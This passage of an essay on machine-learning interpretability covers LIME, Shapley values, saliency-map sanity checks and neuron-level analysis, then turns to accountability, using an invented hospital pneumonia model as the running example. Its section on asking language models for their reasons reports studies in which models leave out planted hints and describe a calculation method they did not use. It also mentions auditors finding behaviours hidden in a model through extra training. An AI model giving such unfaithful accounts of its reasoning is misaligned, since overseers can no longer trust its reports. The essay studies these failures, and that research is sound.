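They illustrate the problem of size with a decision tree too large to take in. To illustrate missing knowledge, they cite a study in which people looked at a drawing of a decision tree and tended to pick the feature in the top question as the most important, even though the drawing contained everything they needed to see that it might not be. For example, suppose the top question separates patients with an average risk of 10% from patients with 12%, and a later question about blood pressure separates 5% from 30%. Blood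 pressure then matters more for the patients who reach that question.

A critic could reply that the conclusion depends on the choice of words. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) defines a model as transparent if "by itself it is understandable". By that definition, a tree that nobody can understand is not transparent, and every transparent model is understandable. Sokol and Vogt invite this reply by defining "transparent" as "comprehensible" in their opening sentence. They also concede that small transparent models are interpretable to readers with the right technical and medical knowledge, so for those readers there seems to be no gap between a small model's transparency and its interpretability.

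The reply deals with the giant tree only by renaming the problem. People would still need a word for models that can be inspected but that nobody understands, and they would still have to say who finds a model understandable. The asthma term supports Sokol and Vogt's argument better than their own example does. Experts can read its simple plot at a glance, but it misleads anyone who does not know about intensive care. A doctor who does know may understand it immediately, but is relying on a fact that the model does not contain. Sokol and Vogt call this background knowledge.

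### One prediction or the whole model

Global understanding means knowing the overall patterns a model has learned, and local understanding means knowing why it gave a particular output. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people need global understanding to look for bias or make scientific discoveries, and local understanding to justify a decision, such as rejecting a loan application.

The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study. A doctor can still find out why one patient has a predicted risk of 93% by sorting the terms by how much each adds for that patient. At the top are 40 inpatient visits in total, 19 of them in the past year. For another patient at similar risk, the top six terms are all drugs, and they suggest aggressive chemotherapy. Together they add 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about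 4.7. (Caruana and colleagues write that they triple the odds, which is too low.)

However, checking one patient at a time is a poor way to find faults. A doctor would see the asthma term only when a patient had asthma, and might then overlook it as one small contribution among dozens. If the doctor did notice it, the finding would at least apply to other patients with asthma, because asthma always contributes the same amount in an additive model without pairs. In the million-parameter network, its contribution could differ from patient to patient.

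Páez regards understanding one output as a local form of understanding the model, and as requiring some grasp of how the model works. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, allows that understanding an output and understanding the model may be different kinds of understanding. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) helps to test Páez's view with a proposal for letting lenders give true reasons for a decision while keeping the model secret. If a model rejects everyone with an income below $5,000, the lender could truthfully tell a 20-year-old applicant that it rejects people who earn less than $5,000 and are 20 or younger, revealing less of the rule.

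But if asked whether they would have got the loan at 25, the applicant might well wrongly say yes. They know a true reason for the decision but fail Páez's what-if test. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the rejection. This might make the applicant more cautious, but it wouldn't tell them that age was irrelevant. The example supports Páez, at least for applicants who want to know what to change.

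### A developer and a nurse

Suppose the hospital replaces its small formula with an additive model of fifty curves. The developer who trained it can read every curve. A nurse in the emergency department sees only the score of 9% and has never heard of log-odds. By the working definition, the model is interpretable to the developer but not to the nurse.

This holds if the purpose is to predict how the score will change when an entry in the record changes. If the purpose is to notice which patients the model would wrongly send home, the developer may fail as well. The developer can see that asthma lowers the score, but may take this for a medical fact. The nurse has taken patients with asthma up to intensive care and could guess why so few of them die, but does not know that asthma lowers the score. The model is therefore not fully interpretable to either of them for this purpose. If the developer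 told the nurse how asthma affects the score, the nurse could object at once, and the model would become more interpretable to the nurse without having changed.

With such a definition, however, a hospital cannot look up a model's interpretability as it can look up its AUC. Sokol and Vogt discuss an alternative from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who ties interpretability to constraints on the model's form drawn from knowledge of the field. One constraint might be that asthma must never lower the predicted risk. A hospital could check this without testing any nurses, and the constraint would have prevented the fault if someone had thought of asthma in advance. But as Sokol and Vogt point out, the approach assumes readers with technical and domain expertise, and a model that satisfies them may still mean nothing to the nurse. The hospital would learn more by testing whether the people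 who will use the score can catch the mistakes they need to catch. The test should give them no more time than they have on a shift, because a nurse with two minutes per patient cannot study fifty curves.

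## Post-hoc explanation: understanding a model that cannot be read directly

The developer of an additive model can at least show the nurse its curves. The million-parameter network has no such curves, so a hospital that used it would have to rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. Some of these methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on secret models as well as complex ones. Others use the model's parameters or the activity of units inside the network.

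### LIME: a small model around one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). They assume that a complicated model may behave simply near any one case, much as a short stretch of a curve is almost straight.

Suppose the network gives a risk of 9% to the patient who is over 65 and has low blood pressure and asthma, and the doctor wants to know why. A program running LIME would take these steps:

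1. Describe the patient as a list of items the doctor understands, such as "low blood pressure" and "asthma".
2. Make several thousand altered copies of the list, each with a random selection of items removed.
3. Run every copy through the network and record the predicted risk.
4. Weight each copy by its similarity to the real patient, so that copies with only a few changes count most.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted copies, and show the doctor its weights.

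In symbols, the explanation is the small model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the network, z is an altered copy and z′ is the same copy written as a list of present and absent items. L adds up the squared gaps between the two models' outputs. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the patient x grows, and σ sets how fast. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of features, at ten in most of their experiments.

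To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues needed to know which features a model had used, so they trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words per review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of the words the models had used. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features in simple models, but people could have read those models without LIME. The test also did not check whether LIME gave the words the right weights. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no faithful linear explanation may exist. They suggest estimating how well the small model fits and showing users the estimate.

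### Shapley values: dividing up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Their method, SHAP, treats the features as the players and the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline as the winnings.

A hypothetical model has two yes-or-no features, A and B. It predicts a risk of 10% for a patient with neither, 20% with A alone, 14% with B alone and 34% with both. A patient with both is 24 points above the 10% baseline, and the question is how many of those points to attribute to each feature.

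The answer depends on which feature is added first. Adding A raises the risk by 10 points for a patient with neither feature, but by 20 for a patient who already has B. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so A receives 15 points. B adds 4 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so it receives 9. The two values sum to the 24 points.

For any number of features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

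F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that does not include feature i. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what i adds to the prediction when the model already has the features in S. With two features, each share is one half, so φ for A is ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (34 − 14) = 15.

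Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that add up one contribution per feature, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions sum to the model's output, a missing feature has a contribution of zero, and a feature's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature adds more in every combination of features.

That uniqueness holds only once someone has decided what the model would predict without a feature, because a network cannot run on a record with gaps. SHAP uses the average output for patients who share the known features. This is hard to compute, so practical versions often assume that features are independent. They can then fill the gaps with values from other patients, which may create impossible patients, such as a pregnant 85-year-old. The explanation depends partly on the network's outputs for these patients, so two programs that fill gaps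 differently can explain the same prediction differently.

For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If 10% of the hospital's patients have asthma, the asthma weight of −0.5 in the pneumonia formula contributes −0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.45 to the log-odds for a patient with asthma and +0.05 for every other patient. A doctor who saw "no asthma" listed as a reason for a higher risk might suspect a software error, although the calculation is correct.

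The two-feature case needs only four predictions, but two hundred yes-or-no features have 2²⁰⁰ combinations, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, so programs estimate Shapley values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if the altered copies have particular weights. A copy that keeps k of M features has the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k(M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. These weights are largest for copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features, whereas LIME's are largest for copies closest to the patient.

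The choice of weights can change the explanation a good deal. If LIME's weights are so narrow that only the patient with both features and the two copies with one feature removed count, A receives 34 − 14 = 20 points and B receives 34 − 20 = 14. Both 15 and 20 are correct values for A, but 15 is A's share of the rise above the baseline, and 20 is how far the prediction would fall without A. A doctor who sees only "A: 15" on a screen needs to know which of these the number measures.

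### Saliency maps and their tests

When a network's input is an image, the features are pixels, and a list of thousands of pixel weights would be useless to a reader. A saliency map shows these weights as a picture, with the pixels that matter most to the output in the brightest colours. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. If the saliency map for a chest X-ray has a bright patch over one lung, this suggests that the network's prediction depended on that area.

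In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In one test, they replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer starting at the output, and redrew the map each time. In another, they trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of the properly trained network.

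Randomising the parameters changed the maps based on the plain gradient and those from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which discard negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels, produced maps that barely changed even when every parameter was random. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. A viewer who saw the outline of a bird could therefore wrongly conclude that the network had recognised it, even though a network with random parameters cannot recognise anything.

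Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, produced maps that still looked like the bird after several layers had been randomized. But the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative had lost almost all relation to the original. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people should not judge maps by eye.

Later tests partly confirmed these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified produces different maps when the model's parameters are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, so its earlier failures do not prove that it is useless for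 every task. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, because a map can change with the parameters and still highlight the wrong pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* notes that the correct map is unknown.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to the person reading it, whether or not it is faithful to the model. The outline of the bird is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation of the predictions for the asthma patients would seem implausible to most doctors, because it would list asthma as a reason for a lower risk.

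They need the explanation that looks wrong, because it reveals the fault. If the hospital limited explanations of the small formula to the two largest terms, the doctor would see low blood pressure (+1.2) and age (+1.0), but not asthma (−0.5). This explanation is short, medically sensible and correct about the terms it includes, but it leaves out the one thing the doctor should worry about. A hospital that chose between explanation methods by asking doctors which was more convincing could easily pick the worse one.

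Ribeiro and colleagues showed how a faithful but implausible explanation can help. They deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it classified animals by the background. They then showed its outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, but recognising the asthma fault takes medical knowledge.

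### The case for not explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals and courts should not be in this position to begin with. The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation that is simpler than a black box cannot match it everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation and discard the black box.
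2. Some explanations are therefore wrong, and the person reading one cannot tell whether it is among them.
3. In decisions about health or liberty, a wrong explanation can lead to serious harm.
4. An intrinsically interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is always faithful.
5. For most such decisions, developers can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the best black box.
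6. They should therefore build one instead of explaining a black box.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age in a nonlinear way, which the simple model would miss and could wrongly attribute to race. Nobody outside the company could settle the matter, because the formula was secret.

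The argument depends mostly on the claim about accuracy, because if interpretable models were much less accurate, patients might be better off with a black box and an imperfect explanation. Rudin says that for data made up of meaningful features, such as age or number of previous offences, complex and simple models often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the data carefully. A list of three if-then rules using age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin expects simple models to do well in general because when many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, so they do not know how much accuracy they would lose.

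The pneumonia results of Caruana and colleagues support the claim, since their readable additive models did at least as well as random forests. The claim is harder to defend for scans and free text, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor and no short formula can summarise a patient's notes. Rudin points to networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with typical examples from the training data, which doctors can look at. But such a network computes similarity in a complex way, so a doctor can see which example it matched without knowing why. The argument is strong for a risk score based on a few dozen admission facts and weaker for a system that reads X-rays. Rudin's proposed rule allows for this difference, because it would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

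Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) reach a different conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They agree that explanations of single predictions are unreliable, but would accept a black box that has passed rigorous tests. They mainly object that an explanation leaves the hardest part, interpreting it, to the reader. A saliency map may highlight the area of a chest X-ray where a doctor would look for pneumonia, but that area also contains the edge of the heart, blood vessels and traces of how the machine took the picture. The map does not show which of these the network used. Doctors will tend to assume that the network used what they would have used, and will trust it more than they should.

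Even a perfectly faithful map would leave this gap, so better methods of the same kind would not remove the objection. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that explanations, like any other output, can fail, and no error rate has been measured for them. They compare black boxes with paracetamol, which doctors prescribe because trials have shown it to be safe and effective, although scientists still disagree about how it works.

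The comparison holds only if the tests resemble trials, because a model with the asthma fault can do well on past records. A trial in which the score influenced who went home could detect the fault, but perhaps only after patients had died. Ghassemi and colleagues also accept explanations as a tool for developers and auditors who study a model's behaviour across many patients. An auditor who plotted asthma's contribution to the score for each of a thousand patients would probably notice that most of the contributions were negative.

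### Explanations as idealisations

The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies to the objection that post-hoc explanations are mere rationalisations because they come from a separate, simpler model. Scientists also learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it helps people understand why a sealed container bursts when heated. Fleisher argues that LIME and similar methods work in the same way. They misrepresent a network in some respects to bring out a pattern in its behaviour, which can help people understand the network better.

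The two-feature model makes it possible to check this. In that model, A and B together add 10 points more than the sum of what each adds alone, but both explanations of the patient at 34% treat the features' effects as additive. The table compares the model's predictions with those a doctor would work out from each explanation.

| Patient has | Model's prediction | Worked out from Shapley values (15 and 9) | Worked out from narrow LIME (20 and 14) |
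|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| A only | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| B only | 14% | 19% | 14% |
| Both | 34% | 34% | 34% |

Fleisher is right that a false explanation can be informative. From either explanation, the doctor would correctly conclude that both features raise the risk and that A matters more. But narrow LIME correctly gives 14% as the model's prediction without A, while the Shapley values give 19%. If the hospital sent home everyone below 15%, a doctor relying on the Shapley values would wrongly conclude that the patient would have been kept in even without A.

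The comparison with science is also weaker because engineers know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down, for example at very high pressure, and use a better equation there. The Shapley values 15 and 9 do not show that the features interact. A model that actually predicted 10%, 25%, 19% and 34% would produce the same values for this patient. The doctor cannot use the explanation to tell the two models apart, and so cannot know when to distrust it.

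A fuller explanation would solve the problem here by giving A 10 points, B 4 and the combination another 10. But two hundred features form 19,900 pairs, and the network may also combine three or more features at a time. Fleisher's reply refutes the claim that a simplified explanation can never give understanding, but it does not answer Rudin's practical worry that the reader cannot tell when the simplification matters.

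### Reading the network itself

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand a network by studying its internal parts. They look for units that respond to something recognisable, then switch them off or strengthen them and see whether the output changes as expected. This can be a more direct test of faithfulness than comparing inputs with outputs, because it changes the supposed cause. Most recent work concerns large language models, which are much larger than the hospital's network.

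*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how internal parts of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku work together to produce an answer. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the researchers found that when the model was given a line of verse ending in "grab it", it already had "rabbit" active internally as a possible rhyme before it began the next line. Many people had assumed that such models choose each word without looking ahead.

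These researchers trained a second model to find meaningful patterns across many of the first model's units, called neurons, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. But the second model only approximates the first, so its faithfulness is again in question.

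In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this detour is mostly unnecessary. On this view, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counts each direction as a "pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. These percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

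An earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison. Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL, the earlier project's model, and now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. That is still a large increase, though Cammarata changed the standard as well as the tools. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture, since neurons may do something quite different in combination.

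Two studies from November 2026 give firmer evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model predict what the neurons do. Given a description, a second AI model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found that the Qwen model makes little use of weak activity, since switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part they studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

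In the Anthropic paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model fires on text about password cracking and on text about the Gospels, which seem unrelated. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, first as part of the program name John the Ripper and then as the name of the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

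Even when individual neurons are readable, however, the model as a whole is not, because it uses so many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token (a word or part of a word) to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. At fifty one-line descriptions per page, describing the neurons the largest model needs for a single token would take more than 5,700 pages.

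Someone still has to select from these pages and may leave out what mattered, as a two-item list leaves out asthma. Selecting well is easier when looking for something in particular. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model through extra training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

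For now, reading a model's internals helps developers and auditors more than doctors. It could reveal that a neuron in the network responds to asthma and lowers the predicted risk, but not why asthma lowers it.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

A doctor who uses a language model can also ask it why it gave an answer, or read the reasoning that many models write out beforehand. These explanations are almost always plausible because they are fluent and use ordinary words. Researchers test their faithfulness by secretly giving the model a reason to change its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

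Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed models worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for choosing A.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages may no longer be typical. The test also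 covers only influences that researchers planted, and a model might report its ordinary reasons more or less faithfully.

Researchers can check a model's stated reasons by reading its internals, without planting anything. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the sum while another determined that its last digit was 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method also gives the correct answer, but the model had not used it.

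Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a technique for detecting the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. They found a limited set of internal representations that the model can report and use in flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Some of the reasoning they detected never appeared in the model's output. If a doctor asks such a model why it advised sending a patient home, its reply may therefore leave out something that affected the advice. To discover the omission, the doctor would need access to the model's internals or tests with altered records.

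## Accountability: being able to answer for a model

Even if a doctor could interpret every neuron in the million-parameter network, that would not determine who must answer to the family of a patient who died after the hospital sent them home with a score of 9%.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a regulator or a single person. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was concerned with new public bodies in the European Union, but *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) reports that his definition has also influenced recent work on algorithms.

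*An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats giving reasons, answering questions and facing consequences as successive steps, which makes it easier to notice when one is missing. A hospital that describes its pneumonia model on its website has given reasons. But it is not accountable to a patient's family if they cannot question anyone, or if no answer could lead to consequences for the hospital.

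### Six questions for the hospital

Williams and colleagues ask who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why and how. They begin with why, because the purpose of holding someone to account largely determines the other answers. The table gives two sets of answers for the invented hospital, assuming it uses the five-parameter formula and sends home every pneumonia patient with a risk below 10%.

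| Question | After the patient's death | In routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | To explain the death and compensate the family if the hospital was at fault | To find faults before they harm more patients |
| How? | A complaint and, if that fails, a court case | A monthly review |
| Who? | The hospital's board | The head of the emergency department |
| To whom? | The family, and then the court | The board |
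| For what? | Sending this patient home | Using the formula with a threshold of 10% |
| By which standards? | The care that a competent hospital would have taken | The hospital's own limit on deaths among patients sent home |

Other purposes would need other forums. A medical council could judge the doctor who followed the score, voters could judge a minister who had paid for the software, and other hospitals could stop buying it. Williams and colleagues call these professional, political and market accountability.

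Mixing up the columns causes trouble. In the monthly review, the head of the department might show that the number of deaths matched the formula's predictions. That would answer the board's question but not the family's, which is about one patient. Williams and colleagues cite the political scientist Jonathan Koppell, who coined the term "multiple accountabilities disorder" for organisations that try to be accountable in the wrong sense, or in every sense at once, and end up pleasing nobody.

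### Responsibility, liability and auditability

Responsibility, liability and auditability are easy to confuse with accountability. People are responsible for a model if their job is to make sure it follows certain rules, even if no one ever asks them about it. They are liable if they have to compensate those it harms, which an insurer can do without explaining anything. A model is auditable if outsiders can get the records they need to check it, even if they never do.

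Interpretability is also different from accountability. A university researcher might download the hospital's formula, study its records and work out exactly why the asthma term is negative. The researcher would then understand the model better than anyone at the hospital, but would not have to answer to the family, because the researcher made no decision about the patient. If the hospital had hired the researcher to approve the formula, the researcher would have had to answer for it, even with the same understanding of how it works.

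### Is accountability a kind of understanding?

The researcher's case suggests that accountability may not belong on a scale of understanding. Bovens treats it as a social relation, and Cooper and colleagues say that it depends on social, legal and political structures. If a new law gave families the right to an answer, the hospital's board would immediately become accountable without learning anything about the formula. People can also be accountable for reasons other than understanding. Cooper and colleagues note that some actors are accountable because of their position in an organisation, or because they have the money to pay.

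But an accountable actor owes the forum a justification, and nobody can justify relying on something they do not understand. A board that told the family only that the software gave 9%, and that hospital policy was to follow it, would have described its conduct without defending it. It would owe the family an answer that it could not give. The family could still punish the board through the courts, but they would not learn why the patient went home.

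How much the board has to understand is less clear. In a 2019 blog post, *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson points out that auditors ask a bank for its accounts, not for a map of its employees' synapses. Bryson argues that regulators likewise need records of what people did when they built, tested and released a network, rather than an explanation of what every weight does, because the law can hold only people accountable.

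Bryson is right that the hospital's board does not need to know a million parameters. But good records alone would not have revealed the asthma fault, because a model with that fault can pass careful tests on past patients. The board also had to know something about what the model had learned. Bryson's post recommends that most commercial systems let people change the inputs and see when the decision changes. Anyone who tried this with the asthma entry would see the predicted risk fall, though they would still need a doctor to recognise the danger.

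Accountability is therefore a relation between people, but a person cannot properly be accountable for a model without understanding it. It makes sense to call accountability the third level of understanding because of what the accountable person has to know, which is broader than a statistician's knowledge and may be shallower. The head of the emergency department can leave the logarithms to others, but has to know how the hospital uses the score.

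### What the accountable person has to know

The head of the department first has to know what the model is for, and that predicting which patients will die under the hospital's usual care does not show who can safely go without that care.

The model's limits matter just as much, and the head of the department can find an important one by listing the sixteen risks the formula can produce. With a threshold of 10%, asthma changes the decision for two kinds of patient. A patient over 65 with low blood pressure has a risk of 14% and stays in hospital, but with asthma the risk is 9% and the patient goes home. A younger patient with low blood pressure and fast breathing stays in at 12%, but goes home at 8% with asthma. In both cases, the hospital would send the patient home because of an additional lung disease. Someone who knew this but could not explain it could not justify using the formula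 on patients with asthma.

The evidence for the model includes how well it did in tests on the hospital's own patients and whether those tests could have detected this kind of fault. Finally, the head of the department needs reasons for relying on the score: why it was better than the doctors' unaided judgement, why the hospital chose 10% rather than 5%, and what a doctor who disagreed with the score could do about it.

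No one has to discover all this alone, because an organisation can be an actor in Bovens's sense, and a board can rely on its statistician. Williams and colleagues describe how this should work. Staff pass information up in a form their superiors can understand, and the superiors can demand more. This arrangement fails if what the developer and the nurse each know about asthma never reaches the board.

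### Four obstacles

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, re-examined these barriers and found that machine learning had made them worse.

Cooper and colleagues call the first barrier "many hands". Different people define the task, collect the data, choose the type of model, train it, compare versions and monitor it in use. Many teams also start with a large company's general-purpose model or toolkit, so they may not know who made the parts. Any of these people could have contributed to a harmful prediction. In the hospital's case, someone chose to predict deaths without recording treatment, someone else set the threshold, and a manager connected the score to the discharge procedure. Each could truthfully say that the formula would have been harmless without the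 others' decisions. Cooper and colleagues point out that interpretability alone does not solve this problem, because understanding a model's computation does not identify the people behind it. They suggest audits at every stage of development, so that a later investigator can connect a harm to the stage that caused it.

Developers can also dismiss an error as an unavoidable "bug". Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a good statistical model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. It would misclassify about 600 of every 10,000 images, and its developers could describe any of these as an expected error. But people decided that 94% was good enough and what should happen to a patient whose cancer the system missed. They can answer for those decisions even if nobody could have prevented the particular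 error.

People can similarly avoid accountability by blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a shooting death on the bullet, which helped cause it but intended nothing. People can blame mathematics too. When journalists found racial bias in the COMPAS score, the company that made it blamed a conflict between mathematical definitions of fairness, and pointed to one by which the score was unbiased. The conflict is real, but the company still had to justify favouring that definition. Cooper and colleagues criticise even the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", because it shifts attention from the people who make and use an algorithm to the algorithm itself.

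The last barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim strong rights over their software and data while using licences and terms of service to disclaim responsibility for harm. Some refuse independent audits because their models are trade secrets. Others blame the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. A hospital that bought a secret pneumonia model on such terms would have to answer to the family for a product it could not examine. The family could fairly ask why the hospital had not refused to buy it.

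Cooper and colleagues do not think these barriers are permanent. For example, researchers could have treated unfair discrimination by models as an inevitable bug, but many came to expect developers to find and correct it. For harms with many contributors, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, which requires the party best placed to prevent a harm to pay for it even if nobody proves fault. This would compensate the family and give the hospital or its supplier a reason to be careful, but it would not by itself give the family an explanation.

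### The responsibility gap

The four barriers make it hard to find the person who should answer. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, there may be no such person. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote, and it may keep changing them in use, so its makers and operators may be unable to do either. It would then be unfair to blame them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

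The argument does not apply to the five-parameter formula, whose numbers no longer change and whose outputs the hospital can list. It is stronger for the million-parameter network, and strongest for a network that keeps learning from each new patient after the hospital approves it.

Even there, the hospital makes choices it can foresee and control. It may not have known that the network would give this patient 9%, but it knew that nobody could predict the network's outputs, and it chose to send patients home based on them. A hospital that gave patients an untested drug could not excuse itself by saying the side effects were a surprise. The hospital needs better reasons for using a network that is less predictable.

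Sometimes knowledge and control exist, but no one person has enough of both. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who observes that traditional theories focus on one person who has both, whereas in technology many people usually act together. The developer and the nurse together had the facts to predict the asthma fault. The hospital had not brought them together, and it could answer for that organisational failure.

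These replies do not cover every case. A hospital might test a network thoroughly, monitor it and keep doctors in charge, and a patient might still die because of a pattern that no reasonable test would have found. Nobody seems to deserve blame for that death, so Matthias's conclusion holds for blame, but not for accountability in Bovens's sense. The hospital can still explain what it did and why, and the family can still judge whether the tests were thorough.

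A hospital may be tempted to close the accountability gap by blaming the person closest to the decision. Williams and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The doctor on duty signed the discharge, but may have had only two minutes to decide and no way to question the model's score. Holding only the doctor accountable would leave out everyone who decided that doctors should work under those conditions.

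### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Two of the largest AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders question them about models that the public cannot examine. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help people with bad intentions and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators access to the information and has them publish evidence and conclusions.

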